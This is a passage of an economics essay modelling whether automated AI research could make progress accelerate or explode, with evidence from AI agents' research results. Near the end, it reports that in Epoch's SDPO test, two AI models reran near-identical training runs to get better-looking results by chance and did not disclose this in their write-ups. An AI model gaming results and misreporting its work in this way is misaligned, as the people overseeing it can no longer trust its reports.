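A Pareto distribution with α at or below 1 has no finite mean. The average of a sample from such a pool keeps growing with the sample's size, because the largest draw dominates it. With α at 0.5, the median idea has a quality of 4, but the best of a million is typically around a trillion, which adds a million to the average. Someone who finds this absurd might conclude that progress can't accelerate when λ and m are both 1, and Jones counts the lack of a finite mean among the drawbacks of the log-Pareto case. But the values of new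 drugs mentioned earlier were compatible with an exponent of two-thirds, so data can at least look as if they come from such a pool over the observed range.

The objection concerns the far end of the tail, which no one has reached. Suppose a pool is Pareto with α = 0.5 but contains nothing above a quality of one million. Its mean is then finite, at 1,000, though far above the median of about 4. With λm at 1, progress still accelerates until the frontier reaches one-ninth of the ceiling, which covers 17 of the 20 doublings in quality between the worst idea and the best possible one.

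Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the same kind of reply about limits on land, energy and other resources in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They agree that something must eventually stop output from growing, but ask whether it will do so soon enough to prevent a period of explosive growth. Ord adds that a model that holds for only a short time may still hold over a large range of capability if A levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point.

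Whether the mean is infinite also depends on the unit of measurement. Let A be software efficiency, with m at 1 and α at 0.8. Now measure each idea by the square root of its efficiency. The tail exponent becomes 1.6, so the mean is finite, and m becomes 2, because labour rises with the square of the new measure. The condition was 1 > 0.8 and is now 2 > 1.6, and progress accelerates in both cases. An infinite mean in one unit can't be a logical obstacle if it disappears in another. (Logarithms are different. Ord's example is chess ratings, which are logarithms of playing strength, so the same improvement in chess programs can look linear or exponential.)

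After the change of unit, the remaining objection concerns how common large improvements are. In a Pareto pool, the share of record-breaking ideas that at least double the record is 2^(−α). If m is 1, so that A is measured by the labour it makes available, and λ is also 1, progress accelerates only if that share is above one half. If researchers duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.5, the share must be above 71%. These thresholds are high for a field where people report many small improvements. However, small improvements may come from modifying the current best method instead of drawing a new one, in which case they are as much evidence against independent draws as against a thick tail.

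The requirement is weaker if λ or m is above 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates that average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across three subfields of AI research. If β is read as describing a Pareto tail, 1.01 gives an α just high enough for a finite mean, and 50% of new records would at least double the old one. Acceleration then comes entirely from λ being above 1. At 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because economists usually take λ to be at most 1. The high value could result from measuring labour by counting the authors who publish in a field. If people in neighbouring fields also contribute and their number has grown faster, the count understates the growth of labour and the estimate of λ is too high.

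A value of m above 1 is easier to defend, since gains in capability may contribute more than equal gains in headcount. With m at 2 and λ at 1, progress would accelerate for any α below 2. But nobody has measured m, and bottlenecks would lower it. The infinite mean is therefore a weak argument against acceleration, though a better one against permanent acceleration, which hardly anyone expects.

### How long an acceleration would last

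A measured value of β or r describes only the part of the tail that the frontier has already reached. A lognormal pool and a Pareto pool can have the same β today and differ only later. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

With Chan and colleagues' central values of 0.39 for λ − β and 1 for m, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and calculate that progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half, after eight or nine doublings. They present this result as conditional on r staying at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appearing.

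Suppose instead that the pool is lognormal, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 today. The number of draws made so far then determines σ, and σ determines how quickly β rises. Growth peaks when β reaches 1.40. The last column shows what the growth rate would be at the same frontier if β had stayed constant.

| Draws made so far | Implied σ | Doublings of A until growth peaks | Peak growth rate, relative to today's | With constant β |
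|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 8 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 1 million | 5.1 | 15 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 billion | 6.3 | 23 | 22 times | about 470 times |

A tenfold acceleration happens only in the last row. In all three rows, r starts at about 1.4 and progress accelerates for a while, so someone who measured r correctly today would be right about the next few doublings but could still be very wrong about the peak. For the same β today, progress accelerates more if people have already drawn a great deal from the pool. If β is still as low as 1 after a billion draws, the tail must be very thick, and it will take many more draws to reach the part where ideas become scarce faster. There is no agreed way to count draws in AI research, where an idea might be a new architecture or a small change to one training setting.

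A lognormal pool has a finite mean, but with σ at 6, a few extraordinary ideas account for nearly all of it, so the average idea is about 66 million times as good as the median one. In any pool that gives acceleration after many draws, with λm near 1, much of the quality must be in ideas that almost nobody finds.

### The effect of luck

All of these results replace the actual best draw with its typical value. In practice, one lucky idea could bring an explosion forward by months, because a better frontier immediately speeds up the search for the next idea. A run of bad luck could delay the explosion. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work out how large this effect is in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*.

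In their model, A stays constant until an improvement multiplies it by a random factor greater than 1. These factors are independent and come from the same distribution, which can have any shape. The wait for each improvement is also random, and the average rate of arrival is proportional to A^(λ−β), so improvements come faster as A grows if λ is above β.

Li and colleagues prove that, in this model, A becomes infinite at a finite date with certainty if r is above 1, and never does if r is 1 or below. The threshold is the same as in the equation without randomness, and it holds for every distribution of the factors. Good luck can't make A infinite when r is below 1, because the rate of arrival falls after each success.

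The date, however, can vary a great deal. For illustration, Li and colleagues use the difference of 0.39 between λ and β from Chan and colleagues, with A initially growing at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Without randomness, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. They stress that such dates are not forecasts. With randomness, the result depends on how large each improvement is:

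| Each improvement | Average date | Range containing 90% of dates | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises A by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| Raises A by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles A | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies A by 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Short and long waits average out when there are many small improvements, but when there are only a few large ones, the first two or three waits largely determine the outcome. Uncertainty about the remaining time also stays the same in percentage terms as the date approaches, even for someone who knows all the parameters and has watched the process so far.

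The Pareto pool is a special case of this model. Suppose m is 1 and draws arrive at random at an average rate of c A^λ. A fraction A^(−α) of them beat the record, so records arrive at a rate of c A^(λ−α), and the ratio of each record to the last has a Pareto distribution with exponent α. Li and colleagues give the exact distribution of the time until the explosion for improvements of this kind. In units of the current average wait for a new record, it is a Gamma distribution with shape parameter r/(r − 1). If λ is 1 and α is 0.5, r and the shape parameter are both 2. With a current average wait of six months, the explosion is a year away on average, but the 90% range runs from about two to 28 months.

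With α at 0.5, the average size of an improvement is infinite, but the date of the explosion still has a finite average and a well-defined spread. The proof doesn't depend on improvements having a finite mean. The average of A itself, however, is infinite if there is even a small chance that the explosion has already happened.

Uncertainty about r matters more than luck if r may be close to 1. Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 for r in one subfield. Li and colleagues fit a lognormal distribution to that interval, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to the explosion is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait in that case is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to come, because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits.

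Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell an accelerating process from a steady exponential one. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. To keep the chance of mistaking either process for the other at 5% or less, the observer needs 130 improvements of 1% each, which take 6.6 months on average and leave ten months to go. If each improvement doubles A, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two. A real observer would know less and would also have to decide what counts as an improvement.

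The threshold result covers any distribution of improvement sizes, but it doesn't cover every distribution of ideas, because the model requires the proportional sizes of new improvements to have the same distribution however high A has risen. Kortum derived the Pareto tail from this condition. A lognormal pool of ideas doesn't meet it, and new records from such a pool eventually arrive more slowly even as the workforce grows. Li and colleagues allow for part of this in a more general version of their theorem, where all improvements are the same size but the arrival rate need not be a power of A. If that rate levels off, there is no explosion, however large r was at the start.

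## Ideas as combinations of earlier ideas

In Kortum's model, nothing researchers find helps them with the next draw, but most inventions reuse earlier ones. Edison tried thousands of materials as light bulb filaments, and once the bulb worked, other inventors could put it into desk lamps, spotlights and headlights. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares this process to cross-pollinating plant varieties at an agricultural research station to get new ones.

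If a recipe can include or omit each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Paul Romer pointed out in 1993 that a child's chemistry set can therefore make more mixtures than there are atoms in the universe. About 266 ingredients are enough, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a review of this literature. Romer thought this left great scope for discovery even if only a tiny fraction of the mixtures is valuable. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof objected, at one of Romer's early seminars, that most of these combinations are surely like chicken ice cream.

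The pace of research depends on the number of recipes, which was Romer's point, and on their quality, which was Akerlof's. It also depends on the resources needed to find out which recipes are good.

### Weitzman's limit

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates Weitzman's argument with a simplified example. Researchers start with 100 ideas and test every pair, and 1% of pairs work. The first 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for the first few rounds, then accelerates sharply, with the number of untested pairs rising from 1.6 million in one round to 153 million in the next.

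Suppose each test costs $1 million. The entire US GDP of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year, enough for 1.6 million pairs but far too few for 153 million. Once pairs outnumber affordable tests, researchers never run short of untested pairs, so the number of new ideas depends only on how many tests the economy can pay for. New ideas raise income, and income pays for more tests, which gives steady exponential growth. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

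Steady growth also requires the success rate to stay at 1%. Growth can stop if combinations become harder to make work, or become infinite if they get easier, perhaps because AI finds the good ones. Weitzman's model allows for all of these cases, so it doesn't determine how quickly ideas get harder to find. It also treats ideas as either useful or useless, whereas a light bulb is valuable mainly because it gives better light than a candle.

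### Jones's recipes

Jones draws each recipe's quality from a distribution, as in Kortum's model, but sets the number of draws, K, to 2^N, where N is the number of ingredients. If N grows exponentially, K grows combinatorially. Ten, 20 and 30 ingredients make about a thousand, a million and a billion recipes. If quality is exponentially distributed, the best recipes typically have qualities of 6.9, 13.8 and 20.7, so the frontier, A, rises in proportion to N and grows by 10% a year if N does.

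A normal distribution has a thinner tail, but combinatorial growth overcomes that too. To reach a quality five standard deviations above the mean, researchers must try about 3.5 million recipes, which takes 22 ingredients. Reaching ten standard deviations takes about 10^23 recipes but only 77 ingredients. In the long run, each doubling of quality takes four times as many ingredients, so A grows at half the rate of N.

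The Weibull distribution, P(x) = e^(−x^b), covers both cases. It is the exponential distribution when the shape parameter b is 1, and its tail resembles that of the normal when b is 2. A larger b means a thinner tail, and the frontier grows at the growth rate of N divided by b. Jones proves that combinatorial growth produces a constant growth rate of this kind only if the tail elasticity eventually rises as a power of quality.

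The lognormal distribution has too thick a tail to meet this condition. With σ at 1 and N growing by 10% a year, the frontier would grow by about 20% a year at ten ingredients, 60% at 100 and 118% at 400. The Gompertz distribution's tail is too thin, so the frontier rises by a fixed amount each year and its percentage growth declines.

The distribution in Jones's model never improves, even though nobody could have invented the smartphone before the semiconductor. Jones explains that new recipes can serve as ingredients in later ones, so the pool of all possible technologies can stay fixed while people reach its contents in a certain order.

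### When AI adds the ingredients

Jones lets the number of researchers grow with the population. The extension to automated research is derived here and isn't in Jones's paper. Suppose that research labour adds ingredients at a rate of c E^λ, and that researchers learn the quality of every recipe each new ingredient makes possible. To reach quality A in a Weibull pool, they need a number of ingredients proportional to A^b. In a Pareto pool without combinations, they needed a number of draws proportional to A^α. The mathematics is otherwise the same, so after absorbing the constants into c,

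dA/dt = c A^(1−b) E^λ

This equation has the same form as the idea production function, with b as idea difficulty. If E = A^m, progress accelerates when λm is greater than b. The same substitution works for other distributions. With 2^N recipes, each distribution behaves like a thicker-tailed one did when researchers made one draw at a time.

| Quality of recipes | Typical best with N ingredients | Behaves like single draws from | β | Progress if λ = m = 1 |
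|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | roughly ln N | exponential | rises without limit | slows down |
| Normal | roughly √(1.4 N) | Pareto, α = 2 | about 2 | slows down |
| Exponential | 0.69 N | Pareto, α = 1 | 1 | constant growth rate |
| Weibull, b = 0.5 | 0.48 N² | Pareto, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | accelerates |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | roughly exp(√(1.4 N)) | log-Pareto, α = 2 | falls towards 0 | accelerates |
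| Pareto, α = 3 | 2^(N/3) | log-Pareto, α = 1 | 0 | accelerates |

The exponential tail is therefore exactly at the threshold. With a normal tail, automated research still slows down, even though each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. With a lognormal or Pareto tail, progress eventually explodes for any λm above zero. If the pool is bounded, combining ideas only helps researchers reach its ceiling sooner.

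Combining ideas also removes the objection about infinite means. A Weibull pool with b = 0.5 accelerates as much as a Pareto pool with α = 0.5 did, but has a finite mean of 2. The average β of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues used for AI research would correspond to an ordinary, almost exactly exponential tail.

Jones also allows the rate at which researchers add ingredients to depend on the number they already have, N, by multiplying the rate by N^φ. A positive φ means that earlier work makes the next ingredient easier to evaluate. β then becomes b(1 − φ), so a normal tail would reach the threshold with a φ of 0.5. The evidence on φ is mixed. Jones notes that patents per person in the United States were fairly stable from 1930 to 1990, which suggests a φ of about zero, and have risen since, which suggests a positive φ. The growing size of research teams would fit a negative φ.

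There is some reason to doubt the explosive cases. If human research already combined ingredients in this way and quality had a lognormal tail, economic growth should have sped up as the number of researchers grew. Instead, growth in income per person has been steady for a century. So either the tail is thinner than lognormal or researchers don't benefit from all 2^N recipes.

### The cost of evaluating recipes

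In the simplest version of Jones's model, where λ is 1 and φ is 0, evaluating a new ingredient takes the same effort no matter how many already exist. But with 100 ingredients, the next one doubles the number of possible recipes, adding 1.3 × 10^30. On average, only 0.69 of these break the record, because each doubling adds about ln 2 records. Researchers must somehow find a record-breaking recipe, if there is one, without testing the rest.

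If every test requires research labour, the number of draws grows only in line with that labour, as in Weitzman's model. Combinations then lose their advantage, and the conditions for independent draws apply again.

Jones replies that the model's prediction about the flow of valuable ideas fits the data, but this supports the premise only indirectly. Jones also argues that only good recipes take time to evaluate, since people can discard chicken ice cream at once. Chess grandmasters often find the best move among a rapidly growing number of lines, and Jones quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. In the simplest version of the model, the number of record-beating recipes per researcher is constant, so the work of developing them would be manageable. But the preliminary sorting would have to become twice as selective with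 every added ingredient, and chess skill is no evidence that this can continue for hundreds of ingredients.

The result changes if researchers can evaluate only pairs of ingredients, because the number of recipes then grows roughly as N² instead of 2^N. With an exponential tail, the frontier rises by a fixed amount each time N doubles, so growth is no longer exponential. With a Pareto tail, pairs still help, and β is α/2, or 1.5 for an α of 3. Evaluating combinations of up to three ingredients would lower β to α/3, which reaches the threshold of 1 for the same α. Even then, the thousandth ingredient would add about half a million recipes to evaluate.

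### AI as a guide to combinations

AI might predict which combinations of ideas are worth testing. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) models this possibility. Its central parameter, here called θ, is the percentage by which discoveries rise when the number of possible combinations rises by 1%. Better prediction raises θ. In the model, the growth rate eventually rises without bound if θ stays above zero, however small, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. If θ falls to zero, discoveries per researcher rise only in line with the number of ideas each researcher can draw on, and the model becomes the standard idea production function.

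Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that θ falls to zero because the complexity of the search eventually overwhelms any technology. AI then speeds up growth for a while without changing the long-run rate. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* finds this convincing, noting that the more than 150,000 subclasses in the American patent classification allow over 10^45,000 combinations. But the economists assumed that AI's effect fades partly to avoid unbounded growth, which they thought would break any reasonable growth model. That assumption is sensible for describing a normal economy, but it can't be evidence against an explosion.

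Researchers with a good predictor don't have to examine every combination, so the size of the space isn't decisive either. Suppose each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of quality, whatever else is in the recipe. Researchers can then find the best of all 2^N recipes with N tests, by testing each ingredient once and keeping the ones that help. If new ingredients stay as good as the old ones, the frontier rises in proportion to N, as with an exponential tail, and β is 1. If each ingredient instead multiplies quality by a fixed factor, β is 0.

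This search works only because recipes resemble each other. Jones's model assumes that their qualities are independent. Under that assumption, an AI could learn nothing about untested recipes from past results and would do no better than chance. The more predictable recipes are, the less they behave like 2^N independent draws. If the resemblance were weak, Jones's results would still hold, as they do for single draws, but a predictor trained on known recipes would then be useful only for recipes close to them.

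The more recent model of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divides research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing) and multiplies their productivities to get overall productivity. AI helps with search at each stage, but people still have to judge which part of the search space deserves attention and whether a result is good enough. The number of combinations that a team can effectively search is again proportional to the number of existing ideas. The economists concede in a footnote that explosive growth is "trivial" to produce in models of combinatorial search, and that they restricted themselves to steady growth as a discipline. They also assume that human judgment will remain necessary for roughly the next ten years, so the model doesn't cover fully automated research.

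Software research looks unusually suitable for guided search. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) lists three conditions under which AI does well: a space too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough data or a way to simulate it. In drug discovery, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but those it selects must still go through clinical trials that take ten years or more. Software can go through nearly every stage, including testing, on a computer. This makes each test faster, but 2^N combinations are still too many to test them all.

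Even AI that is good at guiding research may steer researchers towards familiar combinations. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how dissimilar the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger gains when they do. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, which at first encourages firms to combine more distant ideas. But AI also speeds up rivals, and a distant combination gives them more opportunities to replace the firm that found it. In the baseline simulation, firms combine increasingly distant ideas until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then choose closer ones, while the growth of knowledge keeps rising. With stronger spillovers and easier entry for rivals, the turning point comes at about 25%, and the growth of knowledge starts to fall beyond about 70%.

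The turning points come from illustrative parameters, and the reversal depends on competition. If distant combinations open no extra opportunities for later researchers, automation always makes research bolder. A single company that runs all the follow-up research itself would also have less reason to avoid distant combinations. Still, there are signs of narrowing in practice. Oettl cites an analysis of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%, though the two groups may also differ in other ways. If AI researchers mostly tried small variations on known recipes, the number of draws would grow far more slowly than 2^N.

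### Evidence from drugs and patents

Recombination is common. INET Oxford's *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015) summarises an analysis of the whole American patent record by Hyejin Youn and colleagues, who found that new categories of invention became much rarer from the 1870s and that most innovation since then has been recombination. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measured recombination in anti-allergic drugs by breaking each molecule into standard chemical building blocks. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were new combinations of known blocks and 13% contained a new block. The share with new blocks fell over time.

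In Teng's calibrated model, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% at first and eventually stops it. This supports Weitzman's and Romer's general point. But new blocks are becoming scarcer, which is a problem for combinatorial growth because it needs the number of ingredients, N, to keep growing exponentially. Jones could reply that finished inventions also serve as ingredients, so a count of chemical blocks or patent categories understates N.

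Jones's model, which has a Weibull tail and combinations, leads to the same equation as Kortum's, which has a Pareto tail and no combinations. Telling them apart therefore requires data on the flow of new records, not just on growth rates and researcher numbers. A constant flow of records sustains constant growth in a Pareto pool, but a thin-tailed pool needs an exponentially rising flow because each record tends to beat the last by a smaller percentage. Jones's model produces a rising flow because each new ingredient brings 0.69 records on average and researchers add ingredients ever faster.

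The rise in American patents since 1985 fits Jones's prediction, but changes in patent law could explain part of it, so Jones also looks at 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the legal changes took effect. Patenting grew in 121 of them, and the weighted average growth rate was 3.6% a year. "Breakthrough" patents grew by 3.9% a year from 1950 to 2002, or 2.0% excluding computers and electronics. Academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

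These figures are evidence against a constant flow of valuable ideas, but weaker evidence for combinatorial growth. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow for each product. If the number of products grows with the economy, total patents can rise while each product still receives them at the same rate. Publications are an even looser measure, because a paper doesn't have to improve on the best existing method. Breakthrough patents were also roughly flat from 1950 to 1980, although Jones's model predicts that they would rise with the number of researchers. They then increased about eightfold by 2002 without a matching rise in economic growth. Jones suggests that long delays and measurement problems must be part of the explanation.

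Another prediction of the model is wrong. With an exponential tail, the average gap between the best recipe and the second best stays the same size as the frontier rises, so the leader's percentage advantage shrinks towards zero. If firms' profit margins depended on that advantage, margins and productivity differences between firms would disappear, but neither has. Jones acknowledges the mismatch and says that, if combinatorial growth is right, economists need a different explanation for margins and productivity differences.

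## Which ideas AI researchers can reach

In every model so far, all researchers sample the same pool of ideas. But an AI system might find some kinds of improvement faster and more cheaply than any person, and other kinds not at all. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) model this possibility in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Both are researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They compare AI to a robot that quickly clears the lower branches of an apple tree but can't reach the top, while people pick slowly over the whole tree. A "low" idea is one that AI can find, even if it is valuable or people have overlooked it for years.

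### Fast gains, then a wall

Let s be the share of ideas within AI's reach, x the amount spent on human researchers, and y the amount spent on AI. A small extra unit of spending finds a fixed fraction of the undiscovered ideas within reach, p for people and q for AI. Then

share of ideas still undiscovered = s e^(−px − qy) + (1 − s) e^(−px)

Both people and AI reduce the first term, which covers the ideas within AI's reach. Only people reduce the second.

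Suppose AI can reach 40% of ideas, p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, with spending measured in millions of dollars. The table compares spending everything on people with spending everything on AI. The last column gives the amount of human research needed to find as many ideas as the AI did.

| Spending | People find | AI finds | Human research of equal worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9.5% | 15.7% | $1.7 million |
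| $2 million | 18.1% | 25.3% | $2.9 million |
| $5 million | 39.3% | 36.7% | $4.6 million |
| $10 million | 63.2% | 39.7% | $5.1 million |
| $20 million | 86.5% | 40.0% | $5.1 million |

AI finds more ideas at first, but people overtake it when each has spent about $4.4 million and found 36% of the ideas. At that budget, one team of AI agents is worth one team of people. If both budgets double, people find 59% of the ideas and AI finds less than 40%, so two teams of agents are worth much less than two teams of people. No matter how much is spent on AI beyond the first $10 million, the extra spending achieves only about as much as $45,000 of human research.

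A company that wants the most ideas for its money should start with AI and switch to people when the next dollar finds as many ideas either way. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives

y = (1/q) ln[s(q − p) / ((1 − s)p)]

which is just under $2 million here. By then AI has found a quarter of the ideas, which would have cost $2.9 million with people alone. The company has saved about $0.9 million. From then on, the undiscovered share halves with every $6.9 million spent on people, exactly as it would have without AI. AI has moved research forward by a fixed amount and left its pace unchanged.

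A better model starts the process again. If the next generation can reach 55% of ideas and the one after that 70%, and each finds everything it can, the undiscovered share drops from 60% to 45% and then to 30%. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect one jump in progress per generation. They add that the jumps would probably blur together in practice, because companies release models often, AI also helps people work faster, and human discoveries give AI new things to improve. A rapid series of jumps amounts to accelerating progress only if the jumps grow or the gaps between them shrink.

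### Why one number isn't enough

The idea production function represents the state of technology with a single number, A. Cunningham and Shetty sort most models of automated AI research into those where AI makes human researchers faster and those where it replaces them with cheaper equivalents. In both kinds, better AI raises the pace of progress and keeps it higher, and a deep discovery counts the same as a collection of shallow ones that raises A by the same amount.

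The apple-picking model needs two numbers, the undiscovered share within AI's reach and the undiscovered share beyond it. Take the point where people and AI have each found 36% of the ideas. If people found them, another $1 million spent on AI finds a further 10% of all ideas. If AI found them, it finds under 2%, because it has almost emptied the part of the tree it can reach. A model that records only the total would predict the same gain in both cases. (Other models also use two numbers but split technology differently, into how cheaply AI runs and how capable it is.)

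Limited reach doesn't always produce a wall. If AI could find only 40% of the ideas in Kortum's pool, but the same share at every level of quality, its draws would have the same tail as human researchers' draws, and its best idea would improve just as fast. The apple-picking model has a wall because the number of ideas is finite and each counts only once. In a pool of random draws, a wall appears only if the ideas AI can't reach are mostly the best ones. The pool is then bounded for AI even if it has a Pareto tail for people, and idea difficulty, β, rises without limit as AI approaches its ceiling.

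### When AI extends its own reach

If the ideas are improvements to AI, finding them raises the reach of the next generation of AI. Cunningham and Shetty set human reach at 1 and assume that each generation finds every idea within its reach. The next generation's reach then rises in proportion to the total number of ideas found, once that total passes the minimum needed to build a useful AI researcher.

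Let f be the density of ideas just above the current reach, and g the gain in reach per unit of new ideas. If reach rises by 0.02, AI finds 0.02f new ideas, which raise the next generation's reach by 0.02fg. Each step is fg times as large as the one before, so progress sustains itself only if fg is above 1. If fg is 1.2, the steps are 0.02, 0.024, 0.029 and so on. If it is 0.8, the steps shrink, and reach rises by 0.1 in total before it stalls. The product fg corresponds to k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, but it can change as reach rises. A wide enough band of sparse ideas would stop the process even if ideas were plentiful above it.

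Cunningham and Shetty state the condition as fg > 1 with human discoveries held fixed. Their equations imply a stricter condition within human reach, because people have already found some of the ideas there. If people have found 60% of them, only 40% are left for AI, and fg must exceed 2.5. Beyond human reach, no ideas have been found yet, so the threshold falls back to 1. If fg were 1.5 throughout, self-improvement would fizzle out within human reach and take off beyond it, provided that something else, such as human research or more hardware, got AI past that limit. All of this depends on how dense ideas are beyond human reach, and there are no data on that.

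Assuming that each generation finds everything it can also means assuming that AI labour is practically unlimited. Cunningham and Shetty defend this by saying that companies will keep paying for agents until the returns are low. But experiments need scarce computing power, and a new model may arrive before the old one has found everything it can. In the example, a company that can afford only $1 million of AI work per generation finds 16% of the ideas, although 40% are within reach. Halving the cost of AI would raise the share found to 25%, even if no more ideas came within reach. When AI labour is limited in this way, more or cheaper labour means more progress, much as in the ordinary models.

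Companies don't seem to have run out of useful work for their agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers are using coding agents rapidly more, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest bills at $23,000 a day. That could mean that the agents are still far from exhausting the easy discoveries, or that new models keep bringing more within reach.

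### Improving code that people have already optimised

A shortage of easy discoveries should be clearest in problems people have worked on for a long time. Cunningham and Shetty describe several such problems where AI has still made progress. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses Gemini models to write and revise programs, sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. It also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power by improving how jobs are scheduled.

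In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training of a small language model. Over about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of these changes when he tuned the same code by hand. Most were adjustments to constants and similar details, and each saved about half a percent.

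If the versions were independent draws and Karpathy had already tried 100, the next 700 should contain about two new records, far fewer than the agent's twenty successes. The agent did better because it kept modifying the best version and because its improvements added up instead of competing. In this respect, the apple-picking model describes the search better than Kortum's does. However, the experiment doesn't show where the gains would have stopped, since they continued steadily throughout its two days.

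Both people and AI systems have contributed to records in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a GPT-2-class model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average of about 4% per record. AI systems are credited in only four recent records. Cunningham and Shetty give figures for two of these. Replacing slow Python loops with library calls saved about 1.2%, and merging two operations on the graphics chip saved about 0.9%. By contrast, Muon, a new optimizer from original human research in October 2024, saved 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

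This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. Muon arrived when training still took half an hour, while the AI systems started from code that people had been improving for well over a year. Many of the human records were shallow too. One 8% improvement came from installing a newer version of a software library. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents of March 2026 could advance such problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work, and that a second run would then add little, though they call these estimates loose.

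Later models do better on these tasks, but it isn't clear that they reach deeper ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect ran several on a version of the speedrun without internet access. It found that the models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and handled noisy results, but that none produced a fundamentally new method. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. A higher q alone could explain this gain in speed.

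AI agents have also outperformed people at developing training methods to reduce deception, sycophancy and eight other kinds of bad behavior, as measured on public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, and under the apple-picking model, AI should win when time is short. A comparison over several months would be a better test of the wall.

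### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI report a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked two AI models to invent a way to improve an already trained model, with the goal of matching SDPO, a recent method invented by humans. SDPO teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips.

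GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training. Most of that gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance, and neither was open about it in its write-up. People would have to check every result before building on it.

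SDPO is a demanding standard, however. Epoch chose it after it had succeeded, so the test compares one of the best recent human results with a single attempt by each AI. Most human teams given the same budget would presumably have fallen short too. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match its results. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing the idea wasn't enough, so part of what looks like a limit on which ideas AIs can reach is difficulty in carrying out experiments.

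METR's time horizons give a broader view of how reach changes between model generations. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

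Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal gains in reach, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Since the horizon has kept doubling past 30 minutes, the reach of AI has probably risen a good deal with recent generations, at least for checkable tasks.

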